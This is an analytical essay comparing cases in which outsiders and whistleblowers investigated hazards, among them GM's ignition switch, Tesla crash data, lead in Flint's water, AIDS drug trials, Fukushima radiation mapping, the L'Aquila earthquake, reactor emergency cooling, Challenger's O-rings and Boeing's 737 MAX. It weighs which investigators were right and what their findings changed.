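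This is a better case for outsiders than the Corvair. Hood's claim was true, and anyone with two switches could check it. His finding changed practice, since Cooper used it to question GM's engineers under oath, and the recall followed within a year. It very likely prevented some deaths, although nobody has measured how many, and the cars were already up to ten years old. Fortune's *A radical look at auto safety* (2015) puts GM's recalls for all defects in 2014 at nearly 27 million vehicles, which cost $4.1 billion.

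Even a large defect accounts for few road deaths. Planetizen's *Malcolm Gladwell on Transportation Safety* summarises Gladwell's view that driver error causes far more crashes than mechanical failure. He is right, and this is one reason why the engineers who find faults in particular models have probably saved fewer people than those who worked out how to protect the occupants of any car in a crash.

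### The data in the crashed Tesla

In 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at about 60 miles per hour, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Their lawyers wanted the record of what the car's cameras had detected before the crash, but Tesla said it could not find that data.

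The lawyers turned to a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking data from wrecked Teslas. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that he was already advising them in 2024, when they recovered the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching the units on to see what was left, but he strongly advised against it and worked from a copy instead. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) quotes the Washington Post's report that, in a Starbucks near Miami airport, he took minutes to find the data, which was marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

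The lawyers called a video built with the recovered data their most important evidence, according to a CBS report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Tesla Had Fatal Crash Recording*. In August 2025 the jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver. Local 10's *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (2025) reports an award of $243 million against the company. Tesla denied hiding anything on purpose and asked the court to reduce or cancel the award, according to ITC.ua's *Hacker recovers Tesla's data cache from fatal 2019 crash*.

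The hacker was right that the data existed, and a forensic copy let others confirm it. He did not testify on the broader question of whether Autopilot is dangerous. The verdict gives carmakers a reason to keep better records, but nobody has shown that it changed the system or prevented a crash. Outsiders may also lose the kind of access he had. He spoke to the Post anonymously for fear of retribution, as The Spokesman-Review reported, and said that recovering such data has since become much harder. The independent researchers who took remote control of a Jeep in 2015 also depended on being free to take a car's computers apart.

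### The complaints that nobody follows up

Hood and the Tesla hacker both worked for lawyers who were trying to explain a death. Most outsiders who suspect a fault in a car send a complaint to NHTSA, whose staff must decide whether it points to a real defect. Congress has worried about the agency's defect work for decades. In 1983 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed how NHTSA had investigated reports that rear brakes locked up in GM's 1980 models.

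After GM's ignition-switch recall, the Transportation Department's inspector general examined how NHTSA screened drivers' complaints and published the findings in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015). One employee made the first pass through about 330 complaints a day and set aside roughly nine in ten. Other staff read the rest on top of their normal duties. Some staff who interpreted statistical tests had no training in statistics. The auditors also found that staff had misunderstood how GM's air bags worked, which helps explain why they missed the ignition-switch defect.

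Setting aside nine complaints in ten can be reasonable, since many are about a noisy gearbox or a rude dealer, and some, like those of the Audi drivers, are convincing but mistaken. But someone with only a minute or two for each complaint can't tell whether a driver's foot slipped onto the wrong pedal or the ignition key slipped out of position, because in both cases the driver will say that the car suddenly did something unexpected. Telling them apart takes engineering work, which was paid for through a lawsuit in the Melton case.

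Lawsuits also determine which outsiders appear in the historical record. When an engineer hired for a lawsuit buys a replacement switch and finds it identical to the old one, no recall, hearing or newspaper story follows. Some successes go unrecorded too, because companies often settle on condition that the documents stay secret. Case histories like these can therefore show how an outsider found a fault that a regulator missed, but not how many others looked just as hard and found nothing.

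## Paired case histories of residents and patients who investigated hazards

An outsider's success is easier to explain when another outsider investigated the same hazard and got it wrong. In Flint, Michigan, two groups tested the city's water within six months of each other, and only one was right. Outsiders who investigated AIDS also reached both right and wrong conclusions. Comparing the cases in each pair can suggest which of the six conditions matter.

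### Lead in Flint's water

In April 2014 Flint stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began treating water from the Flint River to save money. Detroit's water contained orthophosphate, a chemical that helps a protective crust form inside lead pipes. Flint added no such chemical, and the more corrosive river water broke up the crust and carried lead to people's taps. Residents complained for months about discoloured water and rashes. Officials told them the water was safe, much as the authorities had dismissed the concerns of residents in Aberfan, the Welsh village where a coal tip later buried a school.

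LeeAnne Walters, a mother with no training in water chemistry, learned from a city test that her tap water contained a lot of lead. She taught herself about pipes and corrosion and found two experts willing to help: a lead specialist at the Environmental Protection Agency and Marc Edwards, a Virginia Tech engineer who had investigated lead in Washington, DC's water a decade earlier. In April 2015, Walters took a long series of water samples at home, which contained between 217 and 13,200 parts per billion (ppb) of lead. A city has to act if more than a tenth of its high-risk homes exceed 15 ppb.

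High lead levels in one house could have come from that house's own plumbing, so Virginia Tech sent 300 test kits to Flint that August. *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis*, by Pieper, Martin and colleagues, lists Walters as a co-author and credits her team of residents with handing out the kits and delivering them to people without transport. Each household left its water standing for at least six hours so that lead could build up, then filled one bottle with the first litre from the tap, a second after 45 seconds of running and a third after two more minutes. Residents returned 277 kits, of which 268 gave valid samples.

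The team had decided in advance to treat the problem as serious if more than 10 per cent of homes exceeded 5 ppb of lead, according to Flint Water Study's *Lead testing results for water sampled by residents* (2015). Of the first 252 samples, 40 per cent exceeded that level. Even if the 48 missing kits had all come back free of lead, the share would have been about a third.

In the full survey, the worst tenth of homes had more than 26.8 ppb of lead in the first litre. The city had reported 6 ppb for the same measure in 2014 and 11 ppb in 2015. People who already distrusted their water may have been more likely to volunteer. But only 32 of the volunteers' homes had lead pipes, far fewer than the half that federal rules require in an official survey. When Pieper and colleagues rebuilt the sample with the required half, the figure rose to 31.7 ppb. City records later showed that the official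 results were so low because the city's testers had sampled only nine homes with lead pipes in 2014 and seven in 2015.

### Lead in Flint's children

Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at Flint's Hurley hospital, checked whether the lead was reaching children. She was an outsider to the water system but not an amateur in medicine. Her hospital already tested young children's blood, so she compared results from January to mid-September 2013 with those from the same months of 2015. Her slides, *#FlintWaterCrisis* (Hanna-Attisha, 2016), report that the share of Flint children with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre rose from 2.4 to 4.9 per cent, or from roughly 18 children to 36, out of about 737 in each period. In the neighbourhoods with the most lead in the water, the share rose from 4.0 to 10.6 per cent. *Elevated blood lead levels in children* (Hanna-Attisha, LaChance and colleagues,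 2016) reported no significant change among children outside the city.

State officials attacked her findings the same evening. She told Democracy Now! that they accused her of "splicing and dicing numbers" and causing near hysteria. The state health department later admitted that its own data matched hers, according to Michigan Public (2015).

The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then analysed 9,422 blood tests from children under six. The table shows the results, taken from *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years* (Kennedy, Yard and colleagues, 2016). The last column compares the odds of a high result with those before the switch, adjusting for the child's age and the season.

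| Period | Tests | High lead | Adjusted odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit water, to April 2014 | 2,408 | 3.1% | 1.00 |
| River water, to 2 January 2015 | 1,694 | 5.0% | 1.46 |
| River water, to 15 October 2015 | 1,990 | 3.9% | 1.28 |
| Detroit water again, to March 2016 | 3,330 | 1.4% | 0.75 |

Only the 1.46 is clearly different from no change. The CDC therefore confirmed that more children had high lead levels, but it found the clearest rise in 2014, before the months Hanna-Attisha had studied. By 2015 many families had probably switched to bottled water because of a separate warning about disinfection by-products. The drop to 1.4 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because more than three quarters of those tests took place in winter, when children's lead levels are usually lower.

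*Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment* reports that the share of Flint children with high lead levels fell from 5.42 per cent in 2011 to 1.85 per cent in 2019, and that the increase after the switch was confined to the summer of 2014. It also raises the possibility that the alarm helped put more children into special education by leading people to expect brain damage. The poisoning was real, but it seems to have been smaller and briefer than much of the coverage implied. The CDC warned, however, that few babies had been tested, although those fed on formula made with tap water probably swallowed the most lead.

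The residents' survey and the blood tests changed practice within weeks. Despite the outside experts' evidence, the governor's office had relied on incorrect information from two state agencies and changed course only in early October 2015, according to Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information* (2016). Flint went back to Detroit water on 16 October and began adding extra orthophosphate in December. In the 145 homes that Pieper and colleagues followed through three summers, the 90th-percentile lead level fell from 23.5 ppb in 2015 to 12.1 in 2016 and 7.9 in 2017. Susan Masten of Michigan State University, who tested high-risk homes separately from August 2017, found 3.9 ppb, according to Flint Water Study (2018).

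Flint meets the three tests more clearly than the Cumbrian farms or GM's ignition switch, because measurements show that exposure fell after the change. The city might eventually have gone back to Detroit water anyway, but its officials were still defending the river water when the results came out. Residents noticed the problem and collected the samples, but the survey would have had little influence without Virginia Tech's laboratory.

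LSU School of Public Health's *A Citizen Science Approach to Evaluating Consumer Water Safety Concerns (2011−2022)* (2024) describes similar projects in Washington and Louisiana. The projects' results often contradicted official assurances, but the researchers who ran them also chose which ones to review, so the sample is selective.

### Sponges and showers

Water Defense, an environmental group founded by the actor Mark Ruffalo, came to Flint in January 2016, three months after the city returned to Detroit water. Its investigator, Scott Smith, had no degree in science or engineering. Worth-Nelson (2018) describes him arriving with sponges called "Waterbugs" and warning residents about the dangers of showering. Melissa Mays, a Flint resident who had worked closely with Edwards, sided with Smith.

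The sponge absorbed chemicals while floating in a bath, and a laboratory then identified them. Nobody had calibrated it against a standard water test, so the results could not show whether a chemical was present at a harmful level, or whether Flint's baths differed from those anywhere else. The sponge could also absorb chemicals from the air. When one sponge picked up acetone, the likely source was nail polish remover in the resident's bathroom. Smith also sampled water heaters and reported between 30 and 1,100 ppb of lead, according to The Ballenger Report's *Flint bathing water has always been safe, researcher now admits*. Because sediment collects in water heaters, those readings were a poor guide to the lead in the water people drank or washed in.

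In September 2015, while Flint was still using river water, Virginia Tech advised that the lead levels it had found were safe for bathing in all but one of the sampled homes. In 2017 Edwards reported that Flint's shower water was similar to that of three other communities and had no unusual level of disinfection by-products. Smith withdrew some of his claims in 2018. He wrote in a post quoted by HuffPost that he should have said serious health effects were "extremely unlikely".

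The harm done by the warnings is harder to measure. An outbreak of shigellosis, a severe form of diarrhoea that spreads when people do not wash their hands, began soon after Water Defense arrived. Edwards and his colleague Siddhartha Roy argued in a journal article that fear of the water had made people wash less. They cited a CDC survey in which nearly 80 per cent of Flint residents said they had changed how they bathed. A reader pointed out that the survey covered only residents with rashes, and the journal published a correction in an *Editor's Note*. Respondents most often said they had changed their habits because of their symptoms, health concerns and media reports. Some residents did wash less out of fear, but they had good reason to be afraid, because officials had wrongly called the water safe for more than a year. Nobody has shown how much of the fear came from Water Defense.

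Both groups had access to the same evidence, since anyone in Flint could fill a bottle from a tap. They differed most in whether other people could check their claims. Virginia Tech used a standard method, published its threshold and could compare its numbers with a federal limit, while Water Defense had a list of chemicals and nothing to compare it with. Walters also had experts to explain the technical issues and an ally inside the EPA, whereas Smith's scientific advisers had little experience working on drinking water.

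The recipients of the warnings had changed too. The state would not listen to a correct warning in 2015, and by 2016 few residents believed the agencies when they rejected a mistaken one. The pressure to act was intense in both years and did not help anyone tell the good survey from the bad one. Edwards also lost some residents' trust when he began saying that the water was improving. In 2018 residents and academics signed a letter of complaint about him, and Benjamin Pauli, an academic in Flint, criticised the way he spoke about researchers who were "supposedly spreading fear and anxiety".

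### How AIDS activists changed drug trials

AIDS activists had to learn a harder subject. In the mid-1980s the disease killed nearly everyone who developed it, and many patients could get an experimental drug only by joining a clinical trial. A trial might give half its patients a placebo, forbid all of them to take other medicines and turn away anyone whose blood counts fell outside set limits. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996), a sociologist's history of the epidemic, describes patients who had chemists analyse their capsules to find out whether they were on the drug. Some shared their pills so that everyone would get at least a little. If patients in the placebo group secretly take the drug, the two groups become more alike and the trial underestimates the drug's effect.

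The activists used this to argue that strict trials were unscientific as well as cruel. In 1988 members of the protest group ACT UP gave new students at Harvard Medical School a mock course outline, and one topic was whether the people in Harvard's trials were genuine volunteers. The activists wanted trials that would produce useful answers in the time patients had left. Epstein points out that they were not rejecting medical science.

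*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) explains how activists without medical training got researchers to take them seriously. They learned the vocabulary, often starting with glossaries they compiled themselves. They spoke for patients whose cooperation the researchers needed. They combined moral arguments with technical ones, such as that it was unfair to exclude people who took other medicines, and that a drug tested only on uncomplicated cases might work differently in ordinary patients. They also joined an existing dispute over trial design, siding with statisticians who preferred broad trials that resembled everyday medicine.

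By 1990 activists had seats on the committees of the government's main AIDS trial network. Researchers admitted a wider range of patients to trials and relaxed the rules on taking other medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released promising drugs earlier. Martin Delaney, a leading San Francisco activist, had personal reasons for wanting patients to judge the risks. He had joined a trial that cured his hepatitis but damaged the nerves in his feet, and he thought the trade-off fair, according to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*. The researchers had stopped that trial because of the side effects.

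Some activists came to regret part of what they had won from the FDA, which had begun to approve drugs sooner by accepting a rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, as a sign that a drug was working. In 1993 Concorde, a large British and French trial, found that giving AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, to people without symptoms raised their CD4 counts but did not help them live longer. Patients with HIV could not tell whether a better CD4 count meant a longer life, whereas patients who later built their own insulin systems could see the effect on their blood sugar within hours.

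In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, whose founders had come from ACT UP, asked the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, a new type of AIDS drug, and called for a larger trial first. Other activists, including Delaney's organisation, were furious. Faster approval gives dying patients a chance at a drug that may work, but once anyone can buy it, few will join the trial that would show whether it does. Drugs of saquinavir's type turned out to be very effective when combined with others, and the amount of virus in the blood proved a much better guide to survival than CD4 counts alone.

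The activists changed practice. The clearest gain in health came from trials of inhaled pentamidine, a drug that prevented the pneumonia that was killing many AIDS patients. Community doctors and their patients ran those trials, and the FDA approved the treatment in 1989 based on the results. Nobody has measured how many lives the wider reforms saved. The combination drugs that cut deaths sharply after 1996 came mostly from company and university laboratories, although activists probably helped patients get them sooner.

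### The professor who denied that HIV causes AIDS

Peter Duesberg had the credentials that the activists lacked. He was a professor of molecular biology at Berkeley, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and a leading authority on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless, and he later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT. But according to a commentary on *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis*, neither he nor the other prominent denialists had ever worked with HIV or AIDS, so his contributory expertise was only in a neighbouring subject.

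Some of Duesberg's early questions were reasonable, because researchers did not yet understand how HIV destroyed the immune system. He said that HIV had not met Koch's postulates, the traditional rules for showing that a microbe causes a disease. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* explains that the accidental infection of laboratory workers and dental patients later supplied the missing evidence. New drugs that attacked the virus also kept patients alive, which was further evidence that it was harmful, but Duesberg did not change his mind.

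The same review describes Christine Maggiore, who tested positive for HIV in 1992. Like many of the treatment activists, she was a patient without scientific training. She began as a volunteer HIV educator, but after meeting Duesberg she founded a group that questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and he joined its advisory board. The Los Angeles coroner attributed her three-year-old daughter's death in 2005 to AIDS-related pneumonia, a finding she disputed. Maggiore died of pneumonia in 2008.

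Denialism did far more harm in South Africa, where one in five pregnant women had HIV around 2000. An amateur helped bring denialist claims to the attention of Thabo Mbeki, who became president in 1999. *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance* traces his interest to a newspaper article by a magistrate with no medical training, who drew on American denialists' claims. In 2000, Mbeki put Duesberg on an advisory panel alongside mainstream scientists. His government questioned whether HIV caused AIDS and delayed antiretroviral drugs for the sick and for pregnant women who could pass on the virus.

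In *Lost Benefits* (2008), Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard compared the number of people who received the drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number the country could reasonably have treated, and multiplied the difference by the benefit of treatment. They estimated that the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths and that 35,000 babies had been born with HIV because of it. The result depends on how many people South Africa could have treated. i-Base reports that the estimate ranged from about 226,000 deaths, if treatment had peaked at 40 per cent of those who needed it, to 503,000, if it had reached the 71 per cent achieved in neighbouring Namibia.

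A later model gives some support to an estimate of this size. In *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, Johnson, May and colleagues (2017) fitted a model to South Africa's death records as well as to surveys of infection. They estimated that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths between 2000 and 2014, and that a prompt programme would have prevented 2.20 million, a difference of about 480,000. This estimate and the Harvard figure cover different years and assume different programmes, so neither exactly confirms the other. Johnson and colleagues also found that models fitted only to infection surveys tend to overestimate deaths, which is a reason for some caution about the Harvard figure.

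Neither estimate shows how many of these deaths would have been avoided if Duesberg had kept quiet. Mbeki also distrusted drug companies and worried about the price of treatment, so he might have delayed it anyway. But Duesberg was a famous scientist who publicly supported a delay that led to hundreds of thousands of deaths, and his support probably made some difference.

Other outsiders helped end the delay. The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' group, sued the government, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered it to provide nevirapine, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother infecting her baby.

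The activists and Duesberg were both fluent in the language of the field, but they differed in their access to evidence. The activists knew from daily experience what patients in trials were doing, whereas Duesberg was interpreting other people's work on a virus he had never studied. Their audiences were also very different. American trial committees were full of specialists who could accept the point about other medicines and reject a bad idea about statistics. Mbeki had no such training, and he gave deniers and AIDS researchers seats on the same panel as though the question were open. Duesberg's most powerful ally was a head of state, which made his error much more dangerous. How people respond when the evidence turns against them also mattered here, though the six conditions don't cover it. Some of the activists changed their position after Concorde.

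### Geiger counters after Fukushima

The last two cases involve different hazards, so the comparison is looser. In both, people outside the responsible agencies measured radiation with instruments they built themselves, but used the readings to make very different kinds of claims.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and radioactive material spread over the surrounding towns and farmland. Official readings were scarce at first, and people could learn little about their own street from a district-wide average. Within weeks a volunteer group called Safecast began mapping the radiation. Ready-made Geiger counters had sold out, so the volunteers designed a detector with a GPS receiver, fixed it to the outside of a car and recorded a reading every five seconds as they drove. They published the data and the detector's design for anyone to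 use. Several of the founders were experienced engineers and technology entrepreneurs, so Safecast was not entirely an amateur project.

Coletti, Hultquist and colleagues (2017) were concerned that Safecast's volunteers might have assembled their detectors badly or used them carelessly. They compared the volunteers' readings with an aerial survey of Fukushima that the US Department of Energy had made soon after the accident. The two sets of readings were highly correlated, though the official ones were generally higher. Some difference is expected because an aircraft averages radiation over a wide area, while a car measures it along a road, often later, after some of the caesium has decayed or washed away. The volunteers' map was therefore a good guide to which places were more contaminated, but less reliable for exact doses.

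Safecast clearly gave people information they had lacked. It is much harder to show that it made them safer, because nobody has measured whether people who used its map received less radiation. The map may have correctly reassured some people that their neighbourhood was less contaminated than they had feared, a benefit that a count of injuries would miss.

### A false alarm in L'Aquila

Giampaolo Giuliani worked as a technician at a physics laboratory near L'Aquila, in central Italy, and studied earthquakes on his own initiative. He built detectors to measure radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock. He theorized that rock under strain cracks before an earthquake and releases more radon. Scientists had investigated this idea for decades without finding a reliable pattern, partly because radon levels also change with the weather and the season.

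Small tremors had been shaking the area since the winter. In late March 2009 Giuliani warned of a damaging earthquake at Sulmona, a town about 50 kilometres away. The earthquake did not come, but the warning alarmed people there, and the authorities reported him to the police for spreading panic.

On 31 March the Italian government's civil protection department brought a group of leading earthquake scientists to L'Aquila. Investigators had recorded a telephone call in which the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, described the meeting as a media operation to calm people down. Before the meeting, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that the scientists saw no danger because the small tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the reporter suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine. He was wrong about the tremors, because a run of small ones slightly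 raises the chance of a large one, although the chance on any given day stays very low.

An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck L'Aquila in the early hours of 6 April and killed 309 people. Many families in the town would go outside after a tremor and spend the night in the square or their cars. Two shocks had come late the evening before, and relatives of the dead told the court that people stayed in bed because of what the officials had said.

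In October 2012 a judge convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution's case was about the reassurance, though many scientists abroad protested that Italy was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

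Giuliani said afterwards that his instruments had warned him. The Italian government appointed an international commission of earthquake scientists, led by the American seismologist Thomas Jordan, which reported in 2011. The commission found no evidence that Giuliani had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake, and noted that at least two of his specific predictions had been false alarms. It also concluded that nobody had shown that radon, or any other supposed warning sign, could reliably predict earthquakes. Giuliani's best-known warning was for Sulmona, so anyone who heeded it by going to L'Aquila would have been in more danger there.

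Giuliani and the Safecast volunteers both had working instruments, so both could collect evidence. Anyone with a detector can check a radiation map by driving down the same road. But checking earthquake predictions requires recording the place, time and size in advance and counting both hits and misses, which Giuliani had not arranged. He also had no allies among the earthquake scientists who could have helped him test the method or persuaded him to drop it.

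The officials were able to judge this report and were right to reject it. But they were under pressure to stop a panic, and they responded with an unfounded claim of their own. They could have said that nobody can predict earthquakes, that the tremors had made a large one slightly more likely, and that anyone in an old stone house who felt safer sleeping outside should go on doing so.

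## Whistleblowers and the outside experts who relied on them

With reactors, rockets, airliners and now advanced AI, the organisation that creates the hazard holds most of the measurements. Flint's residents could sample their own tap water, but nobody outside the nuclear industry can test a reactor's emergency pumps. The organisation's engineers can see the evidence but may lose their careers if they discuss it in public. Outsiders can speak freely and spend years on one question, but they have little to analyse until an insider talks or a hearing makes documents public. The American dispute over emergency reactor cooling in the early 1970s shows what the two groups can do together.

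### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive fission products continue to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must replace it before the fuel melts. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had long counted on the containment building to hold the radioactivity if that system failed. In 1967 an expert task force told the AEC that a molten core might break through the containment. Safety now depended on emergency cooling that nobody had tested at close to full size.

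Between November 1970 and March 1971, AEC scientists in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model with a core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the result was unexpected. The AEC tried to keep it quiet and did not tell the congressional committee that oversaw its work, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria that required reactor owners to show by calculation that the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, would stay below 2,300°F in an accident. At much higher temperatures, cladding reacts quickly with steam, gives off more heat and may become brittle enough to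 shatter.

Daniel Ford, a young economist at Harvard, had come across worrying information about reactor safety while studying the costs of pollution. In early 1971 he took it to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize for experiments on the inside of the proton, joined him. Ford was an amateur in reactor engineering, and Kendall was an outsider from a neighbouring science.

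Their criticisms helped push the AEC into public hearings, which opened in January 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half. AEC employees sat as the hearing board. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) describes the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers and eighteen electricity companies on one side, and sixty citizens' groups, with UCS as their technical arm, on the other. Kendall recalled in a 1986 interview with Finn Aaserud (*Henry Kendall*) that he and Ford had carried the technical case between them.

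The dispute was about whether anyone could trust the AEC's calculations. Its computer codes predicted how fast water would leave through the break, how much emergency water would reach the fuel and how hot the cladding would get. The AEC argued that pessimistic assumptions at each step made up for gaps in knowledge. Ford and Kendall answered that nobody could know whether an assumption was pessimistic without comparing it with experiments, and that the Idaho tests had just contradicted the codes. Hot cladding might also swell and block the channels between the fuel rods.

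Their best evidence came from the government's own experts. In an internal memo of June 1971, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of the AEC's regulatory staff wrote that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to license reactors on that basis. Philip Rittenhouse, who studied fuel failure at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, testified about his doubts and named more than two dozen colleagues who had reservations. Ford, a formidable cross-examiner, could put the insiders' doubts to the officials who had overruled them.

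Few insiders could have done this themselves. Kendall told Aaserud that a nuclear engineering student had stopped helping UCS after learning that a critic would have no future in the field. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, staff at the Idaho site came to believe that their managers got rid of dissenters. Carl Hocevar, the main author of a code that the AEC used to predict fuel temperatures, resigned in 1974 to work for UCS. In his resignation letter, posted online as *AEC Letter*, he complained that the AEC had adopted his laboratory's methods but ignored its reports on their serious limitations.

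The final rule, published in January 1974, lowered the temperature limit from 2,300 to 2,200°F, limited how much of the cladding could oxidise and required the calculations to include specified pessimistic assumptions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, describes the changes to the interim criteria as small but important. The campaigners, who had by then recruited Ralph Nader, did not get the shutdown they wanted. In 1975 a federal appeals court rejected Nader's attempt to make the government close twenty plants or reduce their power, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

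The large experiment that might have settled the argument came years late, partly because the AEC had diverted money to a new type of reactor. The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) facility in Idaho was a real nuclear reactor with about a sixtieth of the heat output of a large commercial one. In December 1978 its operators simulated a complete break in a main pipe. The code had predicted that the fuel would reach 1,350°F and that cooling water would return within 90 seconds. The fuel reached only about 1,000°F and the water returned in 44 seconds, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

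Later tests used more power and impaired the cooling system, but the cladding temperature stayed well below the legal limit. In *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments*, Modro, Aksan and colleagues (1989) conclude that the accident was much less severe than engineers had expected and that emergency cooling worked even when degraded. Only a small part of the emergency water escaped through the break, unlike in the nine-inch model. But the codes had failed to predict an important early rush of water that cooled the fuel before the emergency system did. Newer codes still calculated this badly a decade later.

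Ford and Kendall were therefore right that the calculations were unproven, but the systems were much better than they had feared. The codes' errors turned out to be on the safe side, though nobody had good reason to assume so in 1972. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission relaxed the required methods in 1988 because they were "highly conservative" and were raising the cost of electricity (Federal Register, 1988). It kept the 2,200°F limit. It also considered a large break so unlikely that the choice of method made little difference to public risk.

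That makes it hard to credit the rule with saving lives. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which did melt much of a core, began when the main pumps in the plant's secondary cooling circuit stopped. Rising pressure forced open a relief valve, which then failed to close, and operators misled by faulty indicators shut off the emergency pumps. *Henry Way Kendall*, a memoir by fellow physicists (Bjorken, Friedman and colleagues, 2009), says that his testimony had anticipated some of the problems there. Some of the chemistry was the same, since hot cladding reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, but the hearings had concentrated on large breaks. The clearest gain was that officials had to defend their safety calculations in public for the first time.

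### Roger Boisjoly and the cold O-rings

Roger Boisjoly had the evidence and the expertise, but no outsider heard his warnings in time. He was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, and worked on the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at about 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Boisjoly found soot in the recovered boosters between the first ring and its backup, which meant hot gas had got past the first. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so he suspected a cold ring might not close the gap when the joint flexed at ignition. That July he warned a vice president in a memo that a failure could kill people.

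On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, Boisjoly and his colleagues argued on a conference call against launching below 53°F. NASA's managers objected that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. The engineers could not say at what temperature the seals would fail, and NASA in effect asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The next morning a joint leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

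The engineers had presented temperatures mainly for flights with damaged rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights, which made the link between cold and damage obvious. All four flights with joints below 65°F had ring damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. In 1989 the statistician Siddhartha Dalal and two colleagues used the data available before the launch to estimate at least a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F. Edward Tufte, an expert on data display, later blamed the engineers' charts for failing to show the danger. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied that the engineers had lacked some of the temperatures Tufte assumed they had.

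Boisjoly kept his concern within the chain of command until the accident and became a whistleblower only afterwards, when he gave his memos to the commission. Thiokol then sidelined him, and he left the company. People remember the outsider Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, who dipped a piece of O-ring rubber in iced water on television to show that it lost its resilience when cold. That idea also began with an insider. Donald Kutyna, another commissioner, said years later that the astronaut Sally Ride had quietly given him NASA data on cold O-rings, and that he had steered Feynman towards the question to protect her. NASA redesigned the joint, adding a third ring and heaters, and the boosters flew on 110 more missions without another such failure.

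### What Boeing's whistleblowers got right

Boeing's whistleblowers made many claims, and investigators have confirmed some but not others. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Before the second crash, engineers at Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told Dominic Gates of The Seattle Times about faults in the safety analysis of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The analysis had understated how far MCAS could move the tail, and the system relied on a single sensor. Gates put these points to Boeing and the FAA days before the second crash and published them a week after it, and official inquiries confirmed both.

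John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's factory in South Carolina, said publicly in 2019 that sharp metal slivers were lying near flight-control wiring in the 787 and that defective parts had gone missing. The FAA had found slivers in aircraft that Boeing had certified as clean, and had established that at least 53 faulty parts were missing. Barnett also said that a quarter of the 787's emergency oxygen units might not work. Boeing admitted finding some faulty oxygen bottles, but no investigator has confirmed his figure.

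At Spirit AeroSystems, which built 737 fuselages, the auditor Joshua Dean reported misdrilled holes in a bulkhead that keeps the cabin pressurized. Spirit fired him in April 2023, and Boeing and Spirit disclosed the defect that August. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. An anonymous commenter on an aviation news site, who appeared to have access to Boeing's records, wrote that workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing and that Boeing had no record of removing the panel.

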